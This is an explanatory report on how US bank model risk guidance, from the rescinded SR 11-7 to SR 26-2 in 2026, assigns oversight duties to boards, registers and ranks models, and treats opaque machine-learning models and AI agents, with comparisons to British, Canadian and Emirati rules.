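# Bank model risk management as a template for board oversight of opaque algorithms

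## Model risk and the guidance written to manage it

Model risk is the chance that a firm is harmed by basing a decision on a wrong model or by misusing a good one. Credit scoring is a simple example. A bank enters facts about a loan applicant (income, debts, missed payments) into a formula fitted to the records of earlier borrowers, and the formula estimates how likely the applicant is to default. The bank lends to applicants who score above a cut-off and rejects the rest. Someone at the bank has to decide how far to trust the score, even if no one assesses the applicant individually. Model risk management consists of the policies, staff and tests that a firm uses to find and limit model risk.

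A credit score can do harm by being wrong. A programmer may have made a mistake, or the formula may rest on records from good years in which few people defaulted. Suppose the score puts the chance of default at 2 in 100 when the true figure is 4 in 100. A bank that has 10,000 such loans and loses $10,000 on each default will have priced them to cover $2 million in losses, but it loses $4 million. A sound score can also do harm if the bank uses it on the wrong borrowers. A score built on the records of salaried employees may lead to bad lending decisions about shopkeepers, whose income varies from month to month, even if every calculation is correct.

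In 2011, US bank regulators named two causes of model risk, errors and misuse, in guidance known as SR 11-7, which they rescinded in April 2026. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, adopted in 2017, uses the same wording. The regulators warned that errors can enter at any point from design to implementation, including through poor input data and the shortcuts modellers take to make a complicated problem manageable. They also warned that a bank may misuse a model deliberately, by applying it to a new product or market, or unintentionally, by leaving it unchanged when the bank's market or customers change. Unintentional misuse is probably harder to catch, since nobody makes a decision that a reviewer could question.

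### The regulators and their guidance

Three federal agencies supervise US banks, and a bank's charter largely determines which one supervises it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, is the main federal supervisor of state-chartered banks that have not joined. Each agency employs examiners, who review a bank's files, question its staff and report their findings.

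Supervisory guidance describes what the agencies regard as sound practice, but it is neither statute nor regulation. The agencies adopted both the 2011 guidance and its 2026 replacement without first inviting public comment, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). In practice, guidance carries weight because examiners use it when they review banks. The since-rescinded 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, was formally non-binding, but it did not say so and tied several provisions to "supervisory expectations". In Sullivan & Cromwell's reading, banks could not be sure how an examiner would treat a departure from it.

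### Models, opaque models and agents

In 2011 the regulators defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They divided it into an input component that delivers data and assumptions, a processing component that turns them into estimates, and a reporting component that puts the estimates into a form a business can use. In the loan example these are the facts about the applicant, the formula, and the score as the loan officer sees it on a screen, so a misleading screen is a fault in the model just as a bad formula is. The inputs could consist entirely of expert judgement, as long as the output was a number. In 2026 the agencies added the word "complex" to the definition and excluded simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no such theory behind them.

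The 2026 guidance, which the Federal Reserve publishes as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, also narrowed the definition of model risk. The rescinded 2011 text covered "adverse consequences" of decisions based on wrong or misused output, including poor strategic decisions and damage to a bank's reputation. The 2026 text covers adverse *financial* consequences. It keeps, almost word for word, the warning that a sound model can be risky if a bank misapplies it. It also keeps, with as little change, the request that banks consider aggregate model risk by looking at their models together as well as singly, because several models may share data or an assumption and fail at the same time. The older, wider definition is more useful for a company that uses algorithms outside lending, since a hiring system, for example, can do a good deal of damage before any of it appears in the accounts.

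A model is opaque when its users and reviewers cannot follow, in useful detail, how it gets from input to output. A credit score that is a weighted sum of ten factors is easy to follow, because a reviewer can redo the sum by hand and see which factor led to the rejection. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that no person chose or can restate as a short list of reasons. Opacity can come from commercial secrecy as well as complexity. The Federal Reserve and its sister agencies acknowledge in the 2026 text that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a model it buys from a vendor.

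How much detail is "useful" depends on who needs the explanation. A US lender that refuses an applicant must send an adverse action notice giving its reasons, and an unexplained number is not enough. In November 2026, the OCC suggested how examiners might rate AI systems, including explainability as a factor and tying it to this kind of duty. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the test is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies the bank's legal obligations. Such a rationale might satisfy a lawyer but give a statistician no idea whether the model will work in a recession.

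An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions, such as sending orders or payments, through software tools. A credit scoring model produces a number that a person or another program then acts on, whereas an agent could read the application, ask the customer for a missing payslip, approve the loan and release the money. Banks are beginning to deploy agents that deal with customers, access accounts and start transactions with limited human intervention, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Even a simple agent whose workings are easy to understand can be dangerous. The OCC gives the example of a rules-based agent with authority to start transactions, which could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

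The definitions above do not fit agents well. They concern estimates, and the harm they describe comes from decisions people make based on those estimates. An agent may act without a separate decision to examine.

### From validation to governance, 2000 to 2017

Regulators were writing about bank models well before 2011. The OCC issued examination guidance on credit scoring models in 1997. On 30 May 2000 it issued a bulletin on model risk, OCC 2000-16, which centred on validation, meaning tests of whether a model works as intended, normally done by people who did not build it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve issued a letter on its capital rule for trading risk that included standards for validation and for back-testing, which compares a model's past forecasts with what happened.

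Validation is a good defence against a model that is wrong, but a weaker one against misuse. A tester may correctly approve a credit score for salaried borrowers and never hear that a branch has started using it on shopkeepers.

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 fell between OCC 2000-16 and SR 11-7, and banks lost far more on mortgages and mortgage-backed securities than many of their models had led them to expect. SR 11-7, now rescinded, may have been the regulators' response, but the documents offer only limited support for that reading. The covering letter, which banks in the western states received as the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), does not mention the crisis and cites only "supervisory and industry experience over the past several years". Sullivan & Cromwell attributes the guidance to banks' growing use of models, driven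 in part by new capital rules. One passage in the letter does fit the crisis closely. It says that validation matters in calm periods because loss estimates can then become too optimistic and the available data may not reflect harder times. Readers in 2011 would probably have thought of the crisis, but the link remains an inference.

What the Federal Reserve and the OCC did state, in April 2011, was that earlier publications had focused on validation and that they were widening the scope. SR 11-7, in force until its rescission in 2026, had three parts:

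- **Development, implementation and use.** Developers were to begin from a clear statement of the model's purpose, show that their data suited it, and test the model over a range of inputs, extreme values included. Decision makers were to understand the model's limits and keep to its original purpose.
- **Validation.** People independent of the developers were to examine the model's design, monitor it once in use, and compare its output with real outcomes.
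- **Governance.** The bank was to have written policies, a register of its models, an internal audit of the whole arrangement and someone with authority to restrict a model's use, under a board of directors that kept model risk within its tolerance.

The regulators applied a principle they called effective challenge to all three parts, meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who have the standing to get a model changed. They conceded that none of this would eliminate model risk. Where doubt remained, a bank could limit the use of a model, rely on other information, or adjust the output in a cautious direction, but the regulators said that a bank should not use caution as an excuse to leave a poor model as it was.

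Two parts of the guidance now addressed misuse, which validation alone did not control well. A bank that followed the rescinded text would have had a written purpose for its credit score, a register of where the score was used, and a person able to stop a branch from using it beyond that purpose.

SR 11-7 had no size threshold while it was in force. The Federal Reserve told all the banking organisations it supervised to apply it in proportion to their size and their use of models. The FDIC adopted the text with technical changes in June 2017, adding that it did not expect the guidance to matter for banks with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky. From then until April 2026, all three agencies used essentially the same guidance.

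In March 2021 the three agencies, with the federal regulators for credit unions and consumer finance, asked the industry how it used artificial intelligence and machine learning, what governance and controls were appropriate for them, and what difficulties firms met. regreport.info's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting* (2021) lists credit underwriting among the uses the agencies asked about.

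### The replacement of April 2026 and the examiner framework

In October 2025, before the agencies replaced the guidance, the OCC announced that it would no longer give a community bank negative feedback solely for how often or how widely the bank validated its models (ABA Banking Journal, *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks*, 2025). The OCC counts any bank with less than $30 billion in assets as a community bank.

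On 17 April 2026 the three agencies rescinded SR 11-7 and replaced it with SR 26-2. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's handbook on model risk, its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. The agencies said they wanted to clarify the principles and fit them to each bank's risks and size. They expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a figure that Sullivan & Cromwell thinks they took from the OCC's threshold for community banks. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does business outside ordinary community banking. The agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The new guidance does not cover what boards should do.

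In a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". They tell banks to use their existing risk management and governance to determine the controls for these systems. Other AI remains in scope, so the guidance covers an opaque machine-learning model that scores loan applicants but not a generative chatbot that explains the bank's fees. The agencies drew the line by type of technology, not by how opaque a system is or how much harm it could do.

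In the April bulletin, the OCC promised that the agencies would issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They do not appear to have done so by mid-November 2026. The request was still only planned in June, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The FDIC issued its own request, covered in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but it concerns how the agency examines banks' information technology. The regulatory background in the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (16 November 2026) lists the April guidance and a September framework for state bank examiners, but no interagency request.

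Examiners did not wait for it and by June were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and sanctions screening, and whether they had "kill switches", unnamed sources told CNA's reporters. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October examiners had moved on to asking what limits banks place on AI agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether anyone can audit their decisions, and how a bank would shut one down. That report also relies on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment.

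On 4 November 2026 the OCC, acting alone, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate these systems. Under an executive order of that autumn, US agencies use "Super Intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence, so the term covers quite ordinary systems and does not imply that any of them is more intelligent than people. The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and refers examiners to the April guidance for other systems. It expects to revise the framework regularly.

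The framework creates no requirements, and Steptoe reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own AI. It covers the systems that the agencies left out of SR 26-2, but it is written for examiners of national banks, and there is no equivalent guidance for the people who run those banks. A director who wants to know how to oversee an AI agent can read it to see what an examiner may ask.

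Boards of directors oversee a company's executives on behalf of its owners. Bank boards have rarely been able to follow their bank's models themselves. Under the rescinded SR 11-7 they did not need to, because they could rely on independent staff who understood the models and had the authority to object. That arrangement may not work for opaque models, because the staff may not be able to follow them either. Agents add a further difficulty when they take on management functions, the work that executives normally do: setting prices, buying, hiring, managing cash, allocating capital and planning strategy. Can a method built for bank models let a board oversee algorithms it cannot follow, including ones that do the work of the executives it supervises?

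## What boards are asked to do

In the governance part of SR 11-7, which US regulators rescinded in April 2026, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies held a bank's board "ultimately responsible" for model risk but gave it very little to do with any particular model. Directors were to agree a bank-wide approach with senior management, leave those managers to carry it out, and read their reports. They were also to make sure that model risk stayed within the board's tolerance, meaning the amount of it that they were willing to accept. (Some regulators call this appetite.)

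### The chain of responsibility under the rescinded guidance

The regulators assigned the bank-wide approach, a set of standards for building, installing, using and validating models, to the board and senior management jointly, without dividing the work between them. They were more specific about what the board would delegate. Senior managers were to write policies and see that staff followed them, appoint competent people, oversee model development, evaluate model results, ensure effective challenge, review validators' and auditors' findings, and fix problems promptly.

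Below the board, each model had an owner, generally in the business unit that used it, who was accountable for its performance and had to make sure it was validated. Risk-control staff ran the validation process, monitored the limits on each model and could restrict its use.

Suppose a validator finds that a branch is using a credit score meant for salaried borrowers to assess shopkeepers. Under the rescinded text, risk-control staff would have told the head of lending and senior management, with a plan to correct the problem. Whether the board heard of it depended on senior management, who were to report regularly to directors on "significant model risk" and on compliance with policy. The regulators did not define "significant", so executives had considerable influence over which of their own problems the directors saw.

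Internal audit gave directors another source of information about models. Auditors checked whether the bank's register of models was complete, whether validations happened on time, and whether the validators had the competence, standing and incentives to report bad news. They were not supposed to repeat the validators' work. They reported their findings on models to the board or to a body acting for it, whereas under the 2011 text the validators' findings went only as far as senior management.

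### What reaches a director

The board or its delegates approved the model risk policy and then reviewed it once a year. The policy determines which calculations count as models, how accurate they must be, how large a discrepancy the bank will accept, how often validators test each type of model, and who chooses the models that the bank buys. A director who approves a three-year gap between full validations has accepted that the bank may keep using a lending model through a change in the economy before anyone tests it thoroughly again.

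Tolerance is harder to specify because model risk has no natural unit. Adding the chance that a credit score is wrong to the chance that a trading model is wrong does not produce a total that can usefully be compared with a limit. The regulators supplied no measure in 2011. A bank can instead set thresholds for things it can count, such as overdue validations, and treat a breach as a sign that model risk exceeds what the board accepts.

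The regulators prescribed no format for the periodic report, but they did say that the register of models should include the dates of past and planned validations, whether each model was working properly, and any exceptions to policy. A board report can be little more than a count of these entries. The invented figures below are for a bank with 400 models.

| Line in the report | This quarter | Board's threshold |
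|---|---|---|
| High-risk models in use | 38 | none |
| High-risk models overdue for validation | 4 | 2 |
| Serious validation findings open past their deadline | 7 | 5 |
| Exceptions (models in use before validation is complete) | 3 | 3 |

A director can use this without knowing statistics. Two lines are over their thresholds, so she can ask which four models are late, what depends on them, and why the bank has not restricted their use in the meantime. She should also ask about the exceptions, even though they are within the limit. Under the rescinded guidance, risk-control staff could let a bank use a model before validation was complete, but only temporarily and with controls such as a deadline or limits on use. If the same three models were on last quarter's list, their exceptions are lasting longer than a temporary measure should.

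The count of high-risk models has no threshold because a large number is not bad in itself. A bank with 38 such models under close control may be safer than one with 15 that it neglects. *Guideline E-23*, the model risk guideline from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, distinguishes inherent risk, which a model carries before any controls, from residual risk, which remains after them. Directors probably care more about residual risk, but inherent risk is easier to count.

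### Answering for models that directors cannot follow

Apart from the count of high-risk models, the lines in that table show whether staff have tested models and fixed their faults. The board oversees the testing process and leaves the models themselves to others. At a large bank, the board could hardly review every model itself. *Model Risk*, a benchmarking study by the trade publication Risk.net, reports that one of the largest US banks keeps between 2,500 and 4,999 models. A board that met ten times a year would have to review at least 250 at each meeting to cover them all in a year.

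Directors are used to relying on other people's work, as when they approve accounts that others have prepared and audited. If an examiner asks why the bank trusted its credit score, a director can reply that independent staff tested it and found two weaknesses, and that the bank corrected one and limited its lending because of the other. She cannot explain why the score rejected a particular shopkeeper. That is reasonable for a simple score, because someone else at the bank can explain the rejection.

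Directors are in a weaker position when the process runs properly but still gets the wrong result. If validators test a credit score on time but miss that it puts defaults at half their true rate, the error won't show up in a report that tracks overdue and unfinished work. A better report would compare forecasts with results for the few models that matter most. Any director can understand "Forecast defaults 2%, actual defaults 4%", even if nobody can follow the model. However, this comparison arrives late because borrowers may take years to default. In 2011 the regulators therefore wanted banks to track early signs of performance soon after a model came into use, as well as comparing forecasts with results over the longer period.

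A validator of an opaque model may write that she could not establish why it behaves as it does, recommend approval with close monitoring, and still finish on schedule. The board's report then lists the validation as completed.

In the rescinded text, the regulators said that if a bank could not use an important test, for lack of data for example, it should pay more attention to the model's limitations and keep senior management "fully informed" of them. They did not extend this to the board. Directors who have to answer for opaque models also need to know how many high-risk models the bank has approved even though the validators could not carry out a test they would normally rely on, and what the bank will do if one of those models fails. Many banks would struggle to tell them what the bank will do, since *Model Risk* reports that many do not document failure plans for their Tier 1 models,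 the ones they rank highest.

Directors could also read the executive summaries of five or six model validation reports a year. In 2011 the regulators asked for each report to open with a clear summary of the model's purpose, the results, the main limitations and the key assumptions. These summaries would show directors how much the validators had been able to find out about an opaque model, though not how the model works.

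Directors who oversee the process can therefore answer for the decision to rely on a model as long as they learn what the testers could not test. A report like the one in the table does not include this information.

### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2, the replacement, assigns no tasks to a bank's board of directors. In the Federal Reserve's published text, "Board" refers only to the Federal Reserve's own governing body. The table compares the provisions that concern directors.

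| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011, rescinded) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate responsibility | The board | "Each banking organization" |
| Policies | The board or its delegates approve them and review them every year | Policies should be clear; no approver and no interval |
| Tolerance | Board members keep model risk within it | No mention |
| Reports | Senior management reports regularly to the board | No report to the board |
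| Internal audit | Findings on models go to the board or its delegate | Where a bank uses audit for this, it evaluates rigour and effectiveness; no recipient |
| Known limitations | Senior management is fully informed where important tests are impossible | "Relevant stakeholders" hear of them where a bank uses a model before validation is complete |

PwC's *Model risk guidance, private fund reporting and more* (2026) notes that the new text, which no longer sets specific expectations for the board, also sets none for senior management or management committees. The remaining expectations are general, such as that roles should be clear and accountability well defined. Banks should also consider conflicts of interest and identify the individuals responsible for key activities, from development to monitoring. A bank could do all of this without naming anyone at board level.

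The agencies said they wanted to reduce burden and fit the guidance more closely to each bank. Those aims do not explain why they removed the board in particular from the guidance, but they can support an argument for doing so.

Part of that argument is that the old text drew directors into management detail. It gave several duties to the board and senior management jointly, so a cautious board had reason to do the managers' share as well. Davis Polk's *Key changes under the federal banking agencies’ revised model risk management guidance* (2026) says that the 2011 guidance was widely seen as too prescriptive yet unclear in important places, and that examiners long treated it as if it were law. A board in that position will review the policy every year and record the review in its minutes, even if the directors have nothing useful to add. That leaves less time for other work, such as strategy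 and choosing a chief executive.

Board involvement can also be tailored to the bank, since one with a few simple models needs little of its directors' attention for them. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), from Patomak, a consultancy that advises banks on such changes, suggests that firms with more material model risk may continue to involve their boards while others adjust the practice. SR 26-2 does not prevent a board from keeping every duty it had before.

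The complaint about detail is a fair objection to the annual policy review, but not to setting a risk tolerance. Deciding how much risk to accept is ordinary board work, and executives whose pay depends on lending more are poorly placed to do it alone. The agencies removed both requirements when they could have dropped only the review.

Tailoring lets managers influence how closely directors supervise them, because the agencies leave each bank to choose suitable practices and managers design most of those practices. The rescinded text already allowed banks to apply it proportionately, so the agencies could have given small banks relief without removing the board's duties at large ones.

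Directors have even less guidance on generative and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 excludes. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out the concerns about AI, especially agents. The OCC's November 2026 examiner framework fills part of the gap. Examiners will consider who monitors an AI system and who is accountable for it, as the National Law Review reports, but they should not require a bank to set a separate risk appetite for AI. The bank is to manage the risks under its existing arrangements. Someone still has to work out whether any limits the board has approved for credit and operational losses make sense for an agent that can send payments, but the framework does not assign that task to directors.

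The OCC says the people who review an AI system's actions need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt them. Clicking a button to approve them will not necessarily count as oversight. The OCC wrote this standard for designated reviewers and did not apply it to directors, but a board that passes the model risk policy every year without discussion would fall short of it.

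### Britain, Canada and the United Arab Emirates

Supervisors elsewhere still write about boards, though to very different extents. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *SS1/23* (2023) took effect on 17 May 2024. The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, still listed that text as current in January 2026. *SS1/23* applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA narrowed the scope to these firms after consultation, as its *PS6/23* (2023) explains.

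The governance principle, which appears in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Overview of the principles*, covers much of what the Americans removed. The board sets a clear appetite for model risk, approves the policy, promotes a culture in which staff take model risk seriously, and appoints an accountable individual to run the framework. The PRA expects the bank to allocate this responsibility to the holder of a Senior Management Function, a senior post whose holder has a written statement of responsibilities, and to add model risk to that statement. (A later section deals with what such a person stands to lose.)

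At least once a year, the audit committee should receive a report on how well the bank manages the models behind its financial statements. The external auditors should receive it in time to plan their work. The copy of SS1/23 that Deloitte hosts also provides for a self-assessment, which the bank updates at least annually. The board should see the findings and the plans for fixing any shortcomings, followed by regular progress updates.

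Naming one executive resolves the vagueness of the joint duties in the 2011 American text, because directors know whom to question, but it does not help anyone understand an opaque model. The PRA predicts that clearer accountability will make boards and senior managers more engaged, which is plausible. The British text covers AI more broadly than the American one. It applies to all models that inform business decisions, regardless of technology, and has no equivalent of the exclusion in SR 26-2. It is less clear whether it covers an agent that makes a payment on its own, since such an agent may not "inform" a decision.

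Canada's new guideline covers AI more fully and gives boards much less to do. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version on 11 September 2025, according to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use* (2025). It takes effect on 1 May 2027, so firms are still preparing for it in November 2026. It will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods.

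During the consultation, firms asked whether they could exempt low-risk uses of generative AI, such as having ChatGPT summarise documents, from the requirements for high-risk models. In the covering letter to *Guideline E-23*, Munipalle gave no blanket exemption and left firms to judge such uses through their own risk ratings. He also made no exception for vendors' "black box" models or for vendors that refuse to share documentation.

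Under E-23, the board's role is to receive reports. OSFI makes senior management responsible for defining roles, finding people with the right skills, and ensuring that the board receives appropriate information about model risk. For the wider framework, OSFI refers firms to its general guideline on corporate governance, an area that is itself unsettled. Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release updates for capital adequacy model risk management* (2025) reports that OSFI postponed a draft guideline on governance and accountability and planned to consult instead on the accountability of boards and senior management, with a document expected in January 2026. On the board's role, E-23 alone is closer to SR 26-2 than to the British statement, although a Canadian board should at least receive a report.

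The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) demands the most of directors. Under the CBUAE's *Model Governance*, as carried in its online rulebook in April 2025, the board is responsible for every modelling decision with material implications for the bank. It must also define the bank's appetite for model risk. If that appetite is large, the bank should hold cautious buffers on its model results, extra provisions or possibly more capital. This gives the board a reason to think about the level it chooses, which a threshold for overdue validations may not.

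Each bank must set up a Model Oversight Committee, separate from its existing risk committees, which meets at least quarterly. Most of its members must come from outside the business lines, and all need some technical understanding. The committee approves new models, reviews validation results, and must refer decisions with material consequences to the board or the board's risk committee. It must also report other key decisions to directors and explain its reasons. The validation team reports its findings directly to the board every year, which the American guidance of 2011 did not provide for.

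The board must ultimately approve material modelling decisions, which can be quite technical. The CBUAE counts the choice of data, method, calibration and implementation among the key modelling decisions. The standards require the committee, the chief risk officer and senior management to have technical knowledge, but these articles do not require it of directors. A board in that position will usually approve what the committee recommends.

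Referring decisions to the board makes more sense when they concern how to use a model. Directors may have nothing to add about calibration, but they can decide whether the bank should let an opaque model set loan prices, for how large a portfolio, and with what fallback. These are business questions, which directors can answer without understanding how the model works.

### How far boards engage

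There is little evidence about what directors do with this material, and most of it comes from the people who report to them. A Risk.net article, *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, draws on conversations with senior model risk executives at banks. In their account, boards know what they are supposed to think about model risk and give it formal attention, but many banks treat model risk management as a cumbersome control that exists mainly to satisfy supervisors. When model risk staff or internal auditors report a problem, even a serious one, the bank may note the warning but do little until a regulator steps in. At some firms, managers press the model risk team for a more agreeable result when a model's output is inconvenient.

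These are anonymous accounts from people with an interest in getting more attention, and the article quotes no directors. One executive at a large US bank has some sympathy for boards, accepting that they will always put the parts of the business that earn revenue ahead of a control function.

The same article reports that the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, advocated scrapping SR 11-7, which alarmed model risk managers at those banks. According to the article, the push presumably came from the bank executives who sit on the institute's board. If the managers are right that their banks act mainly when a supervisor insists, the removal of board duties in April 2026 took away some of the pressure on directors to listen. Other banks may have been using the old text as a checklist and will carry on much as before. It is too early to tell which is more common.

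A survey of banks by the Risk Management Association, an industry body, found that 88% of model risk functions report to the most senior risk managers, including chief risk officers (RMA, 2024). Warnings can therefore get within a step or so of the board, but whether they go further is less certain. Risk.net's benchmarking in *Model Risk* found that validation before a model goes into use is strong, but that banks, including some large lenders, then escalate breaches ad hoc. A director who sees a threshold breach reported in one quarter and none in the next therefore cannot be sure that the models improved.

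Interviewees in *The loneliness of the model risk manager* repeatedly named Barclays and JP Morgan as banks where model risk teams feel that others take their work seriously. They attributed this to the background of senior leaders. Barclays' chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, was previously its chief risk officer and before that worked in risk at JP Morgan. A former head of model risk at a large US bank said that banks which do not believe in independent challenge tend to pick a chief risk officer from the business side who will not get in the way. This evidence comes from only two banks and a handful of interviews, but it suggests that directors may affect model risk more through senior appointments than through their use of quarterly reports.

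Model risk executives also told Risk.net that they now try to hold a board's attention by talking about efficiency, automation and faster validation. This may work, but it also encourages boards to judge the function by its speed. Risk.net's later *Model risk* reports that banks are giving these teams more AI work without more resources, and that a third of banks keep no logs for their generative AI models. Without logs, a bank would struggle to tell its directors how often such a model went wrong.

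## The model inventory and the ranking of models by risk

When a board report lists 38 high-risk models, that number depends on which tools staff entered in the bank's model inventory and how high they ranked the risk of each one. The inventory is the register of models that the bank uses, is developing or has recently retired. If a lending team never enters its new credit score, the report can't show that the score is overdue for validation, and the bank looks safer than it is.

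### Deciding what counts as a model

A tool usually enters the inventory because someone in a business unit builds or buys it and recognises it as a model. The 2011 guidance, since rescinded, required model owners to identify new or changed models promptly. To decide whether a tool is a model, the owner has to compare it with a definition, and the American definition became narrower in April 2026.

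| | SR 11-7 (2011, rescinded) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Any quantitative method, system or approach | A *complex* quantitative method, system or approach |
| Theory behind it | Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical | Statistical, economic or financial |
| Output | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative estimates |
| Expert judgement as the input | Covered if the output is a number | Not in the definition |
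| Simple arithmetic, as in many spreadsheets | No exclusion | Outside the definition |
| Fixed rules | No exclusion | Outside, unless statistical, economic or financial theory underpins them |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the guidance |

A credit score fitted to the records of past borrowers is a model under both texts. A spreadsheet that multiplies each branch's deposits by 3% to estimate next year's withdrawals could be a model under the 2011 text, because the 3% is an assumption and the result is an estimate, but under the 2026 text it is simple arithmetic. A rule that rejects anyone who missed a payment in the past 12 months falls outside the 2026 definition if a manager picked the 12 months by instinct. If an analyst picked the period after studying default records, the rule has some statistical theory behind it and the bank could argue either way. The agencies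 do not say how complex a method must be to count as "complex".

A tool outside the definition of a model still needs controls, which the Federal Reserve and the other banking agencies leave to the bank's ordinary risk management. That may work well enough, but the tool no longer has to appear in the inventory that validators and auditors use.

### What an entry records

In the rescinded 2011 text, which the FDIC adopted in 2017, the Federal Reserve and the OCC suggested what a bank should record about each model. An invented entry that follows their list might look like this.

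| Field | Entry for a personal loan score |
|---|---|
| Purpose and products | Estimates the chance of default on personal loans |
| Restrictions on use | Salaried applicants only |
| People responsible | Head of consumer lending (owner); named developer and validator |
| Inputs and their sources | Application form; credit bureau file; the bank's unemployment forecast |
| Outputs and their use | Score for loan officers; also an input to the loan loss forecast |
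| Condition | Working properly; last updated March 2026 |
| Validation | Completed February 2026; next due February 2028 |
| Expected to remain valid until | February 2029 |
| Exceptions to policy | None |

Because the entry restricts the score to salaried applicants, a reviewer can see that a branch is misusing the score if it uses it to assess a shopkeeper. The input and output fields show which models this one depends on and which depend on it. A version for shopkeepers that needs its own validation gets a separate entry, with a cross-reference to the original. Under the 2011 text, each business line could keep its own list, but one named party had to maintain a register for the whole firm.

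SR 26-2 has no such list of fields. The agencies describe an inventory as "common industry practice" and say that an effective one holds enough information to understand the risk of individual models and of all models in aggregate. They mention models in use and under development but no longer mention recently retired ones. Retired models can still matter, because loans that the bank approved using an old score may stay on its books for years.

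### Ranking the entries

A bank cannot test thousands of models equally thoroughly, so it ranks them by risk. In SR 26-2 the ranking starts with exposure, which is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can often measure exposure, for example by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. It then considers the model's purpose, which requires judgement. The agencies generally treat a model as riskier if it helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks. Exposure and purpose together determine the model's materiality.

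Inherent risk comes from the model itself and rises with the model's complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, and weaknesses in its data. The bank considers inherent risk alongside materiality to determine the overall level of model risk, but the agencies supply no formula for doing so. The following three models and their ranks are invented.

| Model | Exposure | Purpose | Materiality | Inherent risk | Overall |
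|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage loss forecast (a short formula) | $20 billion of mortgages | Sets loss provisions in the accounts | High | Low | High |
| Small business credit score (opaque machine learning) | $400 million of loans | Decides who gets a loan | Medium | High | Medium |
| Newsletter selector (opaque machine learning) | None | Chooses which customers receive a newsletter | Low | High | Low |

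The simplest model, the mortgage loss forecast, ranks highest. Suppose it predicts that the bank will lose 1% of its mortgages in a year, or $200 million. If the forecast is too low by a tenth of that amount, the bank is short by $20 million. The opaque small business score predicts losses of 5%, or $20 million, so even an error of half that amount would leave the bank only $10 million short. But the opaque score is more likely to be badly wrong, so a cautious bank could reasonably rank both models high.

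The bank may treat the newsletter selector as immaterial. Under SR 26-2 it may then need only to identify the model, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material. For example, the lending team might decide to use the selector to choose who receives an offer of credit. The code would not change, but the selector's exposure and purpose would, so the bank would have to rank it again. The bank could do so only if someone told the people who keep the register about the new use.

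Because SR 26-2 defines model risk by its financial consequences, a ranking built on it may understate harm to customers. A model that wrongly freezes the accounts of 300 people affects a tiny part of the bank's balance sheet. The bank can account for that harm when it judges the model's purpose, but the agencies give no examples that would lead it to do so.

A broad rank can also hide differences between the models in it. An article from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, gives an example from the years before the financial crisis. For a time, markets and regulators treated all AAA-rated securities as low risk, whether they were ordinary corporate debt or complicated claims on pools of mortgage securities. A bank that sorts 400 models into three ranks simplifies in a similar way, though with less at stake.

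### What the register misses

Model owners have some reason not to register a model, because registration leads to validation, paperwork and perhaps restrictions on its use. An analyst may also never notice that a spreadsheet has become a model when it has grown over five years from a simple sum into a forecast. An internal auditor can check the register's accuracy by comparing each entry with the model it describes. Completeness is harder to check, because the auditor has to look for missing models in another source, perhaps a list of the bank's important decisions or its payments to software suppliers.

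Even the payments to suppliers may not reveal everything. A supplier can add AI functions to a product that the bank already uses, and the bank may not appreciate how the risk has changed, as the National Law Review points out. Many software companies also build their products on AI from yet another company. A bank can therefore depend on an AI provider with which it has no contract and whose name it may not know, according to a second National Law Review article on the OCC's framework. Nobody at the bank has hidden anything in that case. (Testing a supplier's model that the bank cannot inspect is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

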